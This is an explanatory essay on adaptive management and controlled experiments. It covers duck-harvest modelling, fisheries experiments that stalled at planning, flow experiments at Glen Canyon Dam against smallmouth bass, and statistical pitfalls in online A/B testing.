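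By the 2003 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service put 91% of the weight on weak density dependence in births but only 58% on hunting adding to deaths. After the 2019 survey, those weights were more than 99% and 72%. The surveys had nearly settled the question about births. The argument had started over whether hunting adds to deaths, and the odds that it does had moved from even to about 2.6 to 1 in 24 years. Three surveys as informative as the one in the example would have moved those odds slightly further.

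One likely reason is that the two hypotheses differ little at ordinary levels of hunting. Even the 72% needs some care, because the agency warns that a model can forecast well for reasons unrelated to its biology.

By the 2024 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had replaced the four models with a single integrated population model, according to its *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024*. The new model estimates how strongly hunting affects survival and how strongly crowding affects reproduction, with a range of uncertainty for each. This makes biological sense, since the truth may lie between the old extremes. But it also ends the yearly comparison of four named hypotheses, which was easier for an outsider to follow.

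Replacing a model can change the regulations more than new data do. The survey count of pintails, another duck, fell from 2.22 million in 2023 to 1.97 million in 2024. Yet the recommended limit rose from one pintail a day to three, because the agency had adopted a new pintail strategy based on an integrated model. The old limit may well have been too strict, but a hunter who saw only the counts and the limits would think the rule allowed more hunting when there were fewer ducks.

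The mallard programme also had to run without observations in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic stopped its main survey. The agency set seasons from predicted populations and did not update the model weights. The standard error of the mid-continent estimate rose from 0.29 million in 2019 to 1.42 million in 2020. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group 2022 Annual Meeting Report*, the Atlantic Flyway's representatives credited the long record of earlier surveys with making those seasons possible, but feared that administrators would become complacent about monitoring. Participants at the same meeting discussed ways to halve the annual monitoring budget.

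The agency's estimate of mid-continent mallards fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.6 million in 2024, but its calculations still favoured a liberal season for 2025 in all four flyways. *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low*, published in September 2026 by the hunting website Split Reed, reported another bad year for mallards. *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, from Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with close ties to hunters, nevertheless forecast another liberal season in 2027–28. Its panellists blamed the decline on drought and lost wetlands rather than hunting.

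They may be right, and the models support them. But the season has been liberal throughout the later years of the decline, so the counts alone can't show what a stricter season would have done.

Changes to the objective can also cause distrust. In *Change To Federal Mallard Pop Goal and Impact on Seasons*, a post on a hunters' forum, Patterson pointed out that a goal of 8.5 million mallards had disappeared from the calculations for the 2023 season. He thought this explained why the population levels that trigger stricter seasons had shifted. He defends the programme against other hunters, but thought that dropping the goal just as stricter seasons seemed near would help its critics.

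The programme has lasted partly because it requires little extra. The agency has to choose a season every year anyway, its survey record is much older than the programme, and nobody has had to accept a worse season for the sake of an experiment. In August 2026 the Department of the Interior announced in *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) that memoranda would replace the annual federal rulemaking, but the yearly review of harvest levels continues.

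### Most programmes stop at planning

Few other projects have got as far. By 1997, Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts over 20 years. Seven led to relatively large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two others, the participants could not find an experiment that might be practical. The remaining 16 either disappeared without visible results or got stuck developing and refining models.

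His later review, *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, covered more than 100 cases. In most of them, managers never carried out an experimental programme. The few programmes that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice.

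These counts measure different things, because an article may discuss the method without applying it, and some uses may never be published. Walters's 25 cases are only the ones he joined. His standard is also demanding, because he and his colleagues treat "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, and the mallard programme might not meet it. Even so, definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a low success rate, especially one reported by someone who spent much of his career promoting the method.

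### Why the experiments did not happen

In seven of Walters's cases, agencies followed the first model with years of data collection and increasingly detailed simulation. One agency representative called the workshop's models "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters thought this hope was mistaken, partly because errors in population models multiply. The number of young fish per adult is the product of eggs laid, egg survival, fry survival and juvenile survival. If each of the four estimates is 20% too high, the result is more than twice the true value.

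More detail also can't separate causes that changed together in the past. Lake trout collapsed after fishing and parasitic sea lampreys had both increased at about the same time. A model that attributes the collapse to fishing and one that attributes it to lampreys can fit decades of records equally well but imply different policies. Happenstance data from a plant logbook has the same problem.

Models can still rule out explanations. Walters and Josh Korman compared three explanations for why white sturgeon in the Kootenai River failed to reproduce after the Libby Dam was built. Loss of backwater habitat would have caused the failure many years before it occurred, and loss of nutrients several years after. Only reduced summer flows fitted the timing. That result could save managers from paying for unnecessary fertiliser.

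Some researchers did not accept that experiments were necessary. Van Winkle and colleagues argued in 1997 that detailed fish models combined with better habitat models could assess river flows with reasonable accuracy, and much more cheaply than adaptive management. Walters replied that Van Winkle's group had tested its models against deliberate changes in flow, which were themselves management experiments.

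Money was another obstacle, because an ecosystem experiment may require counting rare species and measuring plant growth at many sites for years. Walters suggested cheaper methods, such as paying trained members of diving clubs to count reef fish. Agencies usually preferred to shrink the experiment, which saved money but reduced the chance of detecting an effect. Fish and bird populations can also take a decade or two to respond fully. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $1 million that arrives in 20 years is worth about $550,000 today, while this year's lost catch counts in full.

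Walters accepted that some experiments could not be justified. For example, to find out whether fishing or the environment drives changes in Pacific halibut, managers would have to keep fishing hard while the stock declined. But he thought many objections to experiments wrongly assumed that a safe alternative existed. On the Hudson River, nuclear power plants were drawing in and killing fish larvae. The operators could have coordinated their refuelling shutdowns so that years of higher and lower larval losses alternated, at a cost of several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers that might cost $1 billion. By Walters's reasoning, even a 10% chance of having to build them meant an expected cost of $100 million. He admitted that the operators had no objective way to estimate that chance.

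Another advantage of the Hudson plan was that the operators could return to the old refuelling schedule the following year, whereas a finished cooling tower would stay. Walters considered irreversible changes worse than having only one system to study, and advised managers to look for reversible changes that imitate the irreversible ones.

Opponents also warned that experiments could harm rare species, some of which do well under existing policy. Walters answered that existing policy might harm rare species too. In EVOP, the plant already makes acceptable product at its reference condition, but on many rivers nobody knows whether the present policy is acceptable, so returning to it after a bad experiment offers less protection.

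Some of the resistance came from people protecting their positions. Walters describes agency staff who thought that admitting uncertainty would damage their credibility, and scientists who saw large experiments as competition for research funds. Delay was often the rational choice for a senior official, because the drawbacks of acting are immediate, while the problem may go away or become a successor's responsibility.

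The result could be an expensive change that managers learned very little from. On the Columbia River, dam operators released more water in spring to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Hatcheries, habitat and survival at sea were changing at the same time. Walters suggested alternating high and normal flows in two-year blocks, which would have separated the effect of the water from those other changes and lost less electricity.

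Even a successful programme can be hard to revise. In December 2020 the mallard programme's working group made a general rethink of duck harvest management one of its priorities. According to the Mississippi Flyway's account in the Fish and Wildlife Service report of the 2022 meeting, the work included a survey of managers, a draft problem statement and several rounds of discussion. In March 2022 the Pacific Flyway wrote to the group, calling the effort unwarranted, poorly defined and outside the group's authority. The Pacific Flyway later promised written comments by 20 May but never sent them, and the work stalled. This is only the Mississippi Flyway's version of the dispute, but it shows that an agency can update model weights every year for decades without its partners agreeing on how to revise the programme.

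Some disagreements were about what a healthy ecosystem is. Certain valued species flourished in conditions that dams and canals had created. Below the Libby Dam, for example, anglers valued a rainbow trout fishery that depended on cold, regulated flows, while the endangered sturgeon needed spring floods. An experiment can measure how each species responds, but managers must still decide which one to favour. Walters feared that they would compromise on a modest flood, which would do more harm than fully favouring either species because it would be large enough to damage the trout's spawning but too small to help the sturgeon.

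Environmental groups sometimes opposed experiments as strongly as industry did. In Australia they fought a plan to test the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef. They wanted more reefs closed to fishing and argued that computer models could estimate its effects, but the experiment went ahead.

In a later review, Walters reduced the causes to three: managers lacked resources for monitoring, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and projects lacked people willing to do the hard work of planning and running them. The last is easy to overlook when writing a design document. Most of the experiments under way in 1997 had a single lead agency and a few dedicated people who kept them going.

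### The Fraser River pilot

An early dispute in Canada concerned the safeguard of trying a change on a small scale first. The Fraser River in British Columbia has many genetically distinct stocks of sockeye salmon, and fishing had greatly reduced their numbers. In 1976 Walters and his colleague Ray Hilborn proposed that the fleet catch fewer fish. They expected the stocks to rebuild to much higher and more productive levels, and they wanted to test this on the whole river.

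Biologists at the federal Department of Fisheries and Oceans proposed instead to change the number of spawning fish at just one or a few sites and see whether more spawners produced more young. This would test the same hypothesis with much less effect on the commercial catch.

Walters and Hilborn argued that the pilot would give a misleading answer. Many of the river's old spawning sites were empty. Salmon usually return to the place where they hatched, but some stray, and more may do so when their home grounds are crowded. The large benefit might therefore come from fish recolonising empty sites throughout the river, which might require far more spawners across the system.

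Suppose the biologists double the spawners at one site from 50,000 to 100,000, the site is already full, and 1% of the fish stray. The site produces no more young than before, and the 1,000 strays scatter over hundreds of kilometres of river, where few of them find mates. The biologists would correctly report that extra spawners had not increased production at the site. If they did the same at 40 full sites, production at each site would still not increase, but 40,000 fish would stray, perhaps enough to start new populations. The pilot, which measured only production at one site, would not have shown this.

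The evidence for recolonisation came from another species in the same river. Early in the twentieth century a landslide blocked the way upstream and almost eliminated pink salmon from the upper basin. In the early 1950s observers saw a few thousand spawners in one upriver tributary, presumably strays from the lower river. By the late 1980s several million pink salmon were returning to the upper tributaries.

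A pilot can be too short as well as too small, and a short study could easily have missed this recovery. Pink salmon have a two-year life cycle, so if the run grew steadily from 5,000 to 5 million over 36 years, it increased by about 47% per generation. After ten years it would have reached only 34,000 fish, less than 1% of its eventual size.

The recovery of pink salmon showed that recolonisation was possible in the Fraser, but it did not show that sockeye would do the same. The department's caution was also reasonable from the fleet's point of view, because a full-scale test meant years of smaller catches with no guarantee of larger ones later. A pilot could have given useful information about crowding at the chosen sites, but the two sides disagreed about what would happen between sites. Settling that required changing the number of spawners across much of the river.

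## Experimental water releases from Glen Canyon Dam

Adaptive management got past the planning stage at Glen Canyon Dam in northern Arizona. Since 1996 the dam's operator, the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, has repeatedly changed the flow of the whole Colorado River through the Grand Canyon to test whether the changes could repair some of the damage the dam had done.

The dam has to keep supplying water and electricity during these experiments. It holds back Lake Powell and must release an agreed volume of water to the states downstream each year (7.48 million acre-feet, or about 9 billion cubic metres, in the 2024 water year). Its turbines also generate electricity, which the federal Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) sells to utilities. An experiment can change when the water leaves the dam and through which opening, but not how much leaves over the year.

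Within those limits, the Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 requires the Secretary of the Interior to run the dam in a way that protects the canyon's natural and cultural resources. Before the dam, floods left sandbars along the banks. The sandbars provided campsites and created sheltered water for young fish, and wind blew some of the sand over archaeological sites, helping to preserve them. The dam traps most of the sand and has stopped the floods. It also changed the river's temperature, which affects native fish such as the humpback chub, a threatened species whose largest protected population lives in the canyon.

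### Floods to rebuild the sandbars

For a high-flow release, operators open large outlet pipes in addition to the turbines, so that the river picks up sand from its bed and drops it higher along the banks. The first release, in spring 1996, sent 45,000 cubic feet (about 1,270 cubic metres) of water a second down the canyon for seven days. Sandbars grew, but much of the new sand came from the lower parts of existing bars rather than the riverbed. Scientists concluded that operators should release high flows soon after tributaries bring in fresh sand. Operators timed the November 2004 and March 2008 releases this way and ran each for only 60 hours.

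Since 2012, experimental releases have depended on how much sand reaches the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* explains that storms wash sand out of the Paria River, which joins the Colorado a short way below the dam. Staff add up the sand that arrives from July to November, and if there is enough, the agency may hold a release in October or November. A second release window runs through March and April. For practical reasons, the agency usually decides on an autumn release in October, before the count is complete. It held autumn releases in 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and a three-day spring release in April 2023 that peaked at 39,500 cubic feet a second.

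These floods generally build sandbars. But the amount of sand high on the banks is still falling because erosion continues and the floods are infrequent, according to a February meeting summary from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, and the agency warns that it may contain errors. If the summary is right, the experiment has shown that floods can build sandbars, and the remaining problem is that the agency holds too few of them.

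The floods also affected trout. After the March 2008 flood, young rainbow trout survived unusually well just below the dam, probably because the water had cleaned the gravel and increased the supply of insects. Anglers prize these trout, but the trout eat young chub and compete with them for food. More trout later appeared downstream, where the chub live. Autumn floods have not led to such a clear increase in trout. A team that measured only sandbars would have seen no reason to prefer one season to the other.

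A gentler experiment tested whether steadier flows would help aquatic insects. Midges lay their eggs at the waterline, and the eggs dry out if the river drops. In the summers of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, operators held the flow steady at weekends and let it vary as usual on weekdays. The Bureau of Reclamation reports that caddisflies became more abundant after the first three summers and anglers caught more trout, but that midges, which the scientists had expected to benefit, did not increase.

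### Damaged pipes and a cancelled flood

After the 2023 flood, inspectors found cavitation damage in the outlet pipes. Cavitation occurs when the pressure in fast-moving water drops and vapour bubbles form, which can collapse against a pipe hard enough to wear away its lining and then the steel. A low reservoir makes this more likely because less water sits above the pipes to maintain the pressure. Lake Powell was much lower in 2023 than during earlier floods, so those floods had not shown that releases at low reservoir levels could damage the pipes.

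The Bureau of Reclamation began to reline the dam's outlet pipes. Its guidance discourages long releases through them because they could fail structurally, as the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, points out. If Lake Powell falls too low for the turbines to run, these pipes will be the only way to send water downstream, so wear from an experiment could later threaten the water supply.

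The Department of the Interior then cancelled the autumn 2025 flood, largely because a federal government shutdown had restricted staff and monitoring. The shutdown ran from 1 October to 12 November and covered most of the autumn window, including the weeks when the agency usually decides.

Refusing to experiment without monitoring is a reasonable safeguard. An unmeasured flood still sends water past the turbines without generating power, and it could do harm that nobody notices. The agency that regulates duck hunting had to set a hunting season even when its survey stopped, but dam operators can wait. Waiting has a drawback, though, because the river gradually carries the summer's sand away, so a flood held a year later can't always make up for the missed one.

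### Cold water against smallmouth bass

The turbines take in water at a fixed height. When Lake Powell was full, that water was deep and cold. As the lake shrank, its warm surface layer sank towards the intakes. *Declining reservoir elevations following a two-decade drought increase water temperatures* (2025) reports that, from 2022 onwards, this caused more fish to pass through the dam and made the river below warm enough for non-native species to establish themselves.

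Managers worried most about the smallmouth bass, a predator that could devastate the chub. The warmest release in 2022 was 21 °C, 6.5 degrees above the average yearly maximum of the previous decade (Mihalevich and Hines, 2025, *LTEMP SEIS Cool Mix Flow Summary Report*). In July 2022, someone caught a single young bass in a backwater below the dam. Monitoring crews found more than 1,100 bass in 2022 and 2023.

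The outlet pipes draw colder water from about 100 feet below the turbine intakes, so the operators can cool the river by using both at once. This is called a cool-mix flow. If the turbine water has temperature T₁, the pipe water T₂ and the target is T, the share that must go through the pipes is

f = (T₁ − T) / (T₁ − T₂)

Suppose the pipe water is at 9 °C and the operators want the mixed water to be at 15 °C. If the turbine water is at 18 °C, a third of the release must go through the pipes. If the turbine water is at 21 °C, half must. The pipes have no generators, so that water produces no power. The experiment therefore becomes more expensive as the lake gets lower and warmer, which is also when cooling is most needed.

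Bass start to spawn after the water has stayed at 16 °C for several days, so the agency chose 15.5 °C as its threshold. In 2024 the trigger was three consecutive days above that temperature at river mile 61 (measured from Lees Ferry), which is near the main chub population and about 75 miles below the dam. The sensor there did not transmit its readings, so staff had to go and download them. On 28 June they had data only up to 18 June. When the next batch arrived in the week of 1 July, the river had already been over the threshold for three days. On 3 July officials signed the decision permitting the experiment, and the cold-water releases started on 9 July.

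After that the agencies followed a weekly routine. On Monday, WAPA drew up several hourly release patterns that would lose as little valuable power as possible. On Tuesday, Reclamation tested them in its river temperature models, using a weather forecast. On Wednesday the two agencies chose a pattern, on Thursday Reclamation issued the order, and on Saturday the new pattern began. WAPA, which sold the power, could look for the cheapest pattern but could not approve one that let the river get too warm.

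The first pattern reduced the cost by sending all the water through the turbines during the eight hours of the day when electricity is most valuable. For the other 16 hours, from 10 p.m. to 2 p.m., the pipes released 5,000 cubic feet a second. The daily average was still about 3,300 cubic feet a second of cold water, the amount needed according to the models.

Even so, 32.5% of the river's flow bypassed the turbines over 133 days. Mihalevich and Hines put the lost power generation at 372,341 megawatt-hours, roughly what 35,000 American homes use in a year, and the cost of replacing it at $18.97 million.

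The team also watched for side effects. The pipes spray water through the air, which can leave so much gas dissolved in the river that bubbles form in fish. In mid-August, researchers measured total dissolved gas at up to 114% of saturation, above the Environmental Protection Agency's 110% limit for fresh water. Continuing the experiment was defensible, because the limit on the Columbia River is 125% during releases for young salmon, and nobody confirmed a case of gas bubble injury. However, researchers took the first of these gas samples more than a month after the flows began.

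The rule for stopping the flows relied on a temperature too far downstream to work in autumn. The flows were supposed to end once river mile 61 would stay below 15.5 °C without them, and by late October the forecasts suggested it might. In summer the river warms as it flows downstream, so a cool reading at mile 61 implies cooler water upstream, but in autumn the river cools along the way, and the turbines were releasing water at over 18 °C for most of October. Stopping would have left the water warmest just below the dam, where most of the bass were.

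The agency consulted biologists from five agencies, and those from four advised continuing. On 6 November the Secretary's representative moved the temperature target upstream to the stretch between the dam and Lees Ferry, and the experiment ended on 19 November. Changing a stopping rule during an experiment usually raises suspicion, because people can do it to get the result they want. But this change prolonged an expensive measure for a reason that outside readers can check against the temperature records.

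### How much credit the cold water deserves

Crews found no young bass from 2024 or 2025. At an August 2025 meeting, officials of the Bureau of Reclamation (2025) said the 2024 flows had kept bass from producing surviving young that year. There was no similar river without cold water for comparison.

The yearly record alone is weak evidence. Young bass appeared in 2022 and 2023, when there were no cold-water flows, but not in 2024 or 2025, when there were. If two of those four years would have had no young bass for some unrelated reason, the chance that they would be the two years with flows is 1 in 6.

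The temperature record is stronger, and it shows that the flows cooled the river. At mile 61, the river was over 15.5 °C on 156 days in 2022 and 152 days in 2023. In 2024 it was over on 29 days, only 14 of them after the flows started. Using a river model, Mihalevich and Hines estimated that there would have been about 135 such days in 2024 without the flows. The model's typical error was 0.45 °C, which matters on days when the river was close to the threshold but can't account for a gap of that size.

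Other fish responded in ways consistent with a temperature effect. Green sunfish, which also like warm water, produced fewer young in 2024, while rainbow trout, which like cold water, grew faster. The chub grew at an average rate.

But the crews who counted the bass were also removing them, which left fewer adults to breed. In June 2025 a contractor finished cutting a channel through the backwater where the first young bass had been found, so that cooler water could flow through it. The second year's result therefore reflects at least three measures. Finding no young fish also doesn't prove there were none, although the crews searched with electric currents, nets, snorkels, sonar, artificial nests and tests for bass DNA in the water.

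The cold water was probably the main reason young bass were missing in 2024, but its contribution in 2025 is less clear. Managers could have learned more by alternating years with and without cold water, as Walters suggested for the Columbia River. But the Bureau of Reclamation expected that bass, once established, would be difficult and expensive to control and that attempts would likely fail, so even one year without cold water might have left bass in the river permanently.

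### Who decides

A technical team from the agencies reviews the condition of the river and makes a recommendation on each experiment. The Secretary of the Interior then makes the final decision.

A stakeholder committee, the Adaptive Management Work Group, advises the Secretary. Its charter, reprinted in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), provides for 25 seats. Seven go to the states that share the river, six to tribes, and two each to environmental groups, recreation interests and buyers of the dam's power. WAPA and Arizona's wildlife department have one each. The other four belong to Interior agencies, which cannot vote. The Secretary appoints the members, and the Secretary's representative chairs the meetings.

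The Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center, part of the U.S. Geological Survey, does most of the measuring. It does not run the dam or sell the power, so it has less reason than Reclamation or WAPA to favour a particular result. Scientists from outside the programme review its work, and the government consults the tribes separately from the committee.

This arrangement separates measurement from operation, but it gives the committee no power to start or stop an experiment. The technical team's deliberations are also less open than the committee's, and at the May 2026 meeting some members asked for more transparency and wider participation.

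### The decision in 2026

The 2025 experiment was much smaller. The agency moved the temperature target upstream to river mile 30, paused the flows on 5 August when the river cooled, resumed them on 12 August and set 20 October as the latest end date. It expected to bypass less than a quarter as much water as in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River mile to keep below 15.5 °C | 61 (moved upstream in November) | 30 | 15 |
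| Latest end date | None fixed | 20 October | 20 October |
| Replacement power | $19 million | $6.5 million | $24–25 million |
| Young bass found | None | None | Flows not held |

The next snowpack was the worst on record, and by May 2026 Lake Powell was about 24% full. Models predicted that the river would pass 15.5 °C in early or mid-June. The technical team's leaders recommended a third round of cold water, and most of the team agreed. The target was closer to the dam than the initial targets of the two earlier experiments, but the water was warmer and the estimated cost was higher than in 2024. WAPA thought the cost could reach $40 million. The team also considered a 12-hour flood for 23 June, but support was mixed. Some members worried about running two experiments at once, which would have made the results harder to interpret.

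In February, Wayne Pullan, Reclamation's regional director, said the agency could not skip a year and hope for the best, because nobody had studied what would happen. By late March he was less sure, and warned that it would look bad if the agency bypassed the turbines and Lake Powell fell too low to generate power later that year.

In an email obtained by the Associated Press (2026), Pullan told the committee on 6 August that there would be no cool-mix flow because of "significant hydropower generation concerns under already strained system conditions". The agency planned to remove more fish and alter more backwaters instead. When the decision was announced, the river below the dam was at about 20.5 °C and had regularly been over the threshold for more than a month, so the bass had already had weeks of warm water.

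The utilities that buy the power welcomed the decision. Matt Rice of the conservation group American Rivers, who sits on the committee, called it disappointing but not unexpected. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reported that the scientific thresholds for releases had been met but the administration had decided against the releases. A trigger in this programme only starts a discussion, and the Secretary can still reject a release even when the measurements are clear and the technical team has recommended it.

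The year without cold-water flows, 2026, may help scientists judge whether the earlier flows worked. Finding many young bass would strengthen the case that they did, although the comparison will be unequal because the water below the dam was also much warmer in 2026 than in the treated years. If few young bass turn up, the extra removals may be the reason.

### Tribal objections to killing fish

Removing fish had already caused a dispute in the canyon. From 2003 to 2006, crews stunned fish with electricity near the mouth of the Little Colorado River and killed thousands of rainbow trout to protect the chub. The Pueblo of Zuni objected. Zuni people trace their emergence into this world to the Grand Canyon and regard the living things in its waters as kin. To them, killing so many fish there was a serious wrong that could harm their community. The Hopi and other tribes also objected to killing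 in a place they hold sacred.

The evidence that the removals worked was also less clear than it had seemed. Trout numbers fell near the Little Colorado, but they also fell in an upstream stretch where crews had removed no fish. The upstream decline showed that something else was reducing the trout, which counts from the treated stretch alone could not have revealed.

The Bureau of Reclamation called off removal trips planned for 2010 and held further consultations. Under the policy that followed, crews would remove trout near the Little Colorado only if monitoring showed a need. They would try to move the fish alive to other waters, and any they killed should be put to use, for example as food. This made removal slower and more expensive, but it dealt with part of the objection to killing fish and wasting them.

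The policy did not settle the disagreement over whether to kill fish, and the 2026 decision made removal more important again. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the Zuni had only an alternate on the stakeholder committee in August 2026, and both of their places on its technical subgroup were vacant. In May, tribes had expressed interest in forming their own group to help plan the programme's workshops. They also supported more high-flow releases, which help preserve cultural sites.

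### Arguments over cost and pace

When the dam generates less, WAPA has to buy electricity elsewhere. It pays from the Basin Fund, which holds revenue from the dam's power and also pays for equipment. Mihalevich and Hines report that the 2024 experiment led managers to postpone infrastructure investments. Utilities objected that their customers were bearing the whole cost of protecting the fish. Leslie James, who represents them on the committee, asked what alternative could consistently cost more than $20 million to $30 million a year. Supporters of the flows replied at the May 2026 meeting that most of the hydropower loss came from the falling reservoir.

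The dispute reached Congress in 2025, when members introduced bills that would direct the agencies to study the effects of the new operating plan on the Basin Fund, power production and grid reliability. The bills included no funding, according to April minutes from the Bureau of Reclamation (2025).

James's concern about an open-ended yearly cost is reasonable, because cold water stops bass from breeding but they can still come through the dam. Pullan himself said in 2025 that the first year's success had given time for longer-term measures. The agencies have studied barriers to keep fish out of the intakes and a device that would let the turbines draw colder water, but have built neither.

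That delay is the main complaint in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Threatened Fish in Grand Canyon* (2026). In November the group gave notice that it would sue Reclamation and the Fish and Wildlife Service. It argues that a 2016 ruling under the Endangered Species Act directed Reclamation to pursue ways of keeping harmful fish from passing through the dam, and that a decade later the agency had studied the options but put no meaningful measure in place. The group and the utilities disagree about releasing cold water, but both have reason to want a permanent solution.

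The programme's budget for 2026 was about $10.6 million after a cut of roughly 15%, and about four-fifths of it went to the Geological Survey. This budget for a year of science across the whole canyon was little more than half the cost of replacing the electricity lost to one summer of cold-water releases. The agencies were nevertheless preparing for further cuts of 5% or 10% in 2027.

The programme can move quickly when it has to. It changed the river's flow every week in 2024, and on 27 September it ordered more cold water within the week because the river was getting too warm. Its long-term planning is much slower. In September 2017 the committee opened an item on how to plan the next 20 years, and the agencies decided to address it partly by agreeing on measures of the canyon's condition. By August 2025 they had finished the measures, but the report was still under review.

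## Controlled experiments on live websites

The scientists at Glen Canyon had to compare one year with another because they had only one river. A website with millions of users can run two versions at the same time, so the same holidays, news and network faults affect both. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 of these comparisons a year by 2020.

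These companies test so much partly because their staff are bad at predicting what will work. About two-thirds of the ideas they tested failed to improve the target metric. On search engines, which engineers had already tuned for years, 80% to 90% failed.

### Splitting the users

The simplest web experiment is an A/B test, in which a control group gets version A, usually the existing one, and a treatment group gets version B. A program combines each user's ID with a code for the experiment and scrambles the result into a number, for example from 0 to 99. Users with numbers below 50 might get version B. Within an experiment, the same ID always produces the same number, so people see the same version each time they visit. A new code for the next experiment reshuffles the users, and one person can be in dozens of experiments at once.

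*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that a team at Microsoft that compares a metric before and after a release can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more, because usage varies so much from day to day, while a randomised comparison can often detect changes below 1%. Small effects still need far more data, as they do in a chemical plant. A test for a 0.5% change needs 400 times as many users as a test for a 10% change.

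### Starting small

Splitting users evenly between the old and new releases gives the most information for a given number of users, but it exposes half of them to any bug in the new release. Teams therefore often begin with a canary test, in which they give the new release to a small random share of users and compare them with a similar group on the old one.

At the companies that Kohavi and colleagues describe, software manages most of this process. An experiment starts with a small percentage of users in a single data centre. The platform calculates a scorecard about every 15 minutes. If a guardrail metric, such as the crash rate, gets worse than a preset limit, the platform automatically shuts the experiment down. If no key metric has got worse after several hours, the platform raises the percentage and adds data centres. The early scorecards cover too few users to show whether the new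 version is better, so the team judges that from one or two weeks of data.

Xia and colleagues combine A/B tests with a sequence of audiences, or rings. Each ring has its own test, and the release moves to the next ring out only if it meets the current ring's criterion.

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | The feature works, and no guardrail metric worsens by more than about 10% |
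| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | The same guardrail limit, and no fall in use of the product |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature has its intended direct effect, with no harm to guardrail or success metrics |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The feature improves a success metric or its own direct measures |

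A study examined hundreds of rollouts of Microsoft Office apps in 2018. A guardrail metric changed by a statistically significant amount in 35% of rollouts in the two staff rings and about 30% in the two outer rings. Of the affected rollouts in the staff rings, 79% showed the change within three days. Some of these changes may have been improvements, and some were probably chance. The team used a 1% significance level, and with 20 independent guardrail metrics, 18% of harmless releases will trigger at least one false alarm. Most changes in the staff rings were large, between 10% and 50%, but that is weak evidence that they were real, because only a large change can reach significance among a few hundred people.

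An average can also hide harm to a large group. In 2017 the Word team tested a new default view on Android devices that made documents easier to edit. Most of the outside volunteers who sent comments liked it, and one success metric rose by about 2.5%. But engagement rose only among the roughly 30% of users who created or edited a document during the test, and fell among those who only read. Users also left the default view within five seconds 13% more often. Comparing editors with readers isn't quite fair, since the new view may have turned some readers into editors, but the extra switching supports the same conclusion. The team released a more limited version.

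Netflix engineers had a similar problem with the delay between pressing play and the film starting. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) point out that a release can leave the average delay unchanged while a few users wait much longer. Users with slow connections are also the most likely to cancel over a longer wait. The paper's method therefore compares the whole distribution of delays.

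When a new version succeeds, the company gives it to everyone, which ends the comparison. To keep measuring, a team can leave a small random group, called a holdout, on the old version for weeks or months. For example, a company might judge a change to a 30-day free trial by how much people use the product in the first few days, then use a holdout to check whether the change leads more people to pay. People in the holdout go without the improvement, which is a good reason to keep the group small.

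### Counting the groups

These comparisons work only if the assignment is random. A simple check is to count the users in each group. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test designed for an even split that ended up with 821,588 control users and 815,482 treatment users. The control group's share was 50.2%, which looks harmless.

If *N* users are split at random into two groups, the number in either group has a standard deviation of √*N*/2. Here *N* is 1,637,070, so the standard deviation is about 640. The control group has 3,053 more users than half the total, a difference of 4.8 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large about twice in a million experiments, so the platform marks the result as invalid. With 1,000 users, the same percentages would mean groups of 502 and 498, a difference that chance often produces.

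A sample ratio mismatch is a gap between the planned and actual split of users that is too large to be due to chance. It matters because the missing users are seldom typical. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the MSN website that increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall because some people used the longer carousel so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them from the data. Once the team fixed this, the result reversed. About 6% of Microsoft's tests had a mismatch, and its platform withholds the results of any test that fails the check.

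A mismatch can also make a harmful change look good. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide on Lukas Vermeer's website, reports a real test in which 2.48% of 9,463 control users and 2.51% of 7,681 treatment users took the action the site wanted, such as buying something. The new page took about five seconds longer to load, and nearly 1,800 treatment users were missing from the data. If none of them took the action, the true treatment rate was 2.04%, 18% below the control rate.

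Such faults can go unnoticed for years. The media site Upworthy tested headlines by showing different versions to randomly chosen readers, and researchers later published an archive of 32,487 of its experiments. Matias, Munger and colleagues warned in *Author Correction* (2024) that 7,004 of them, from 2013 and early 2014, were probably not properly randomised. The likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to reduce the load on a site. It seems to have served only one version at a time.

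### Looking too often

A team that gets a scorecard every 15 minutes has 96 chances a day to see a false alarm. As with the EVOP committees, checking the results five times at even intervals, each time at the 5% significance level, raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. The rate is lower than the 23% expected from five independent checks because each check includes all the earlier data. With ten checks it is nearly 20%, a result that the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* traces to medical statistics.

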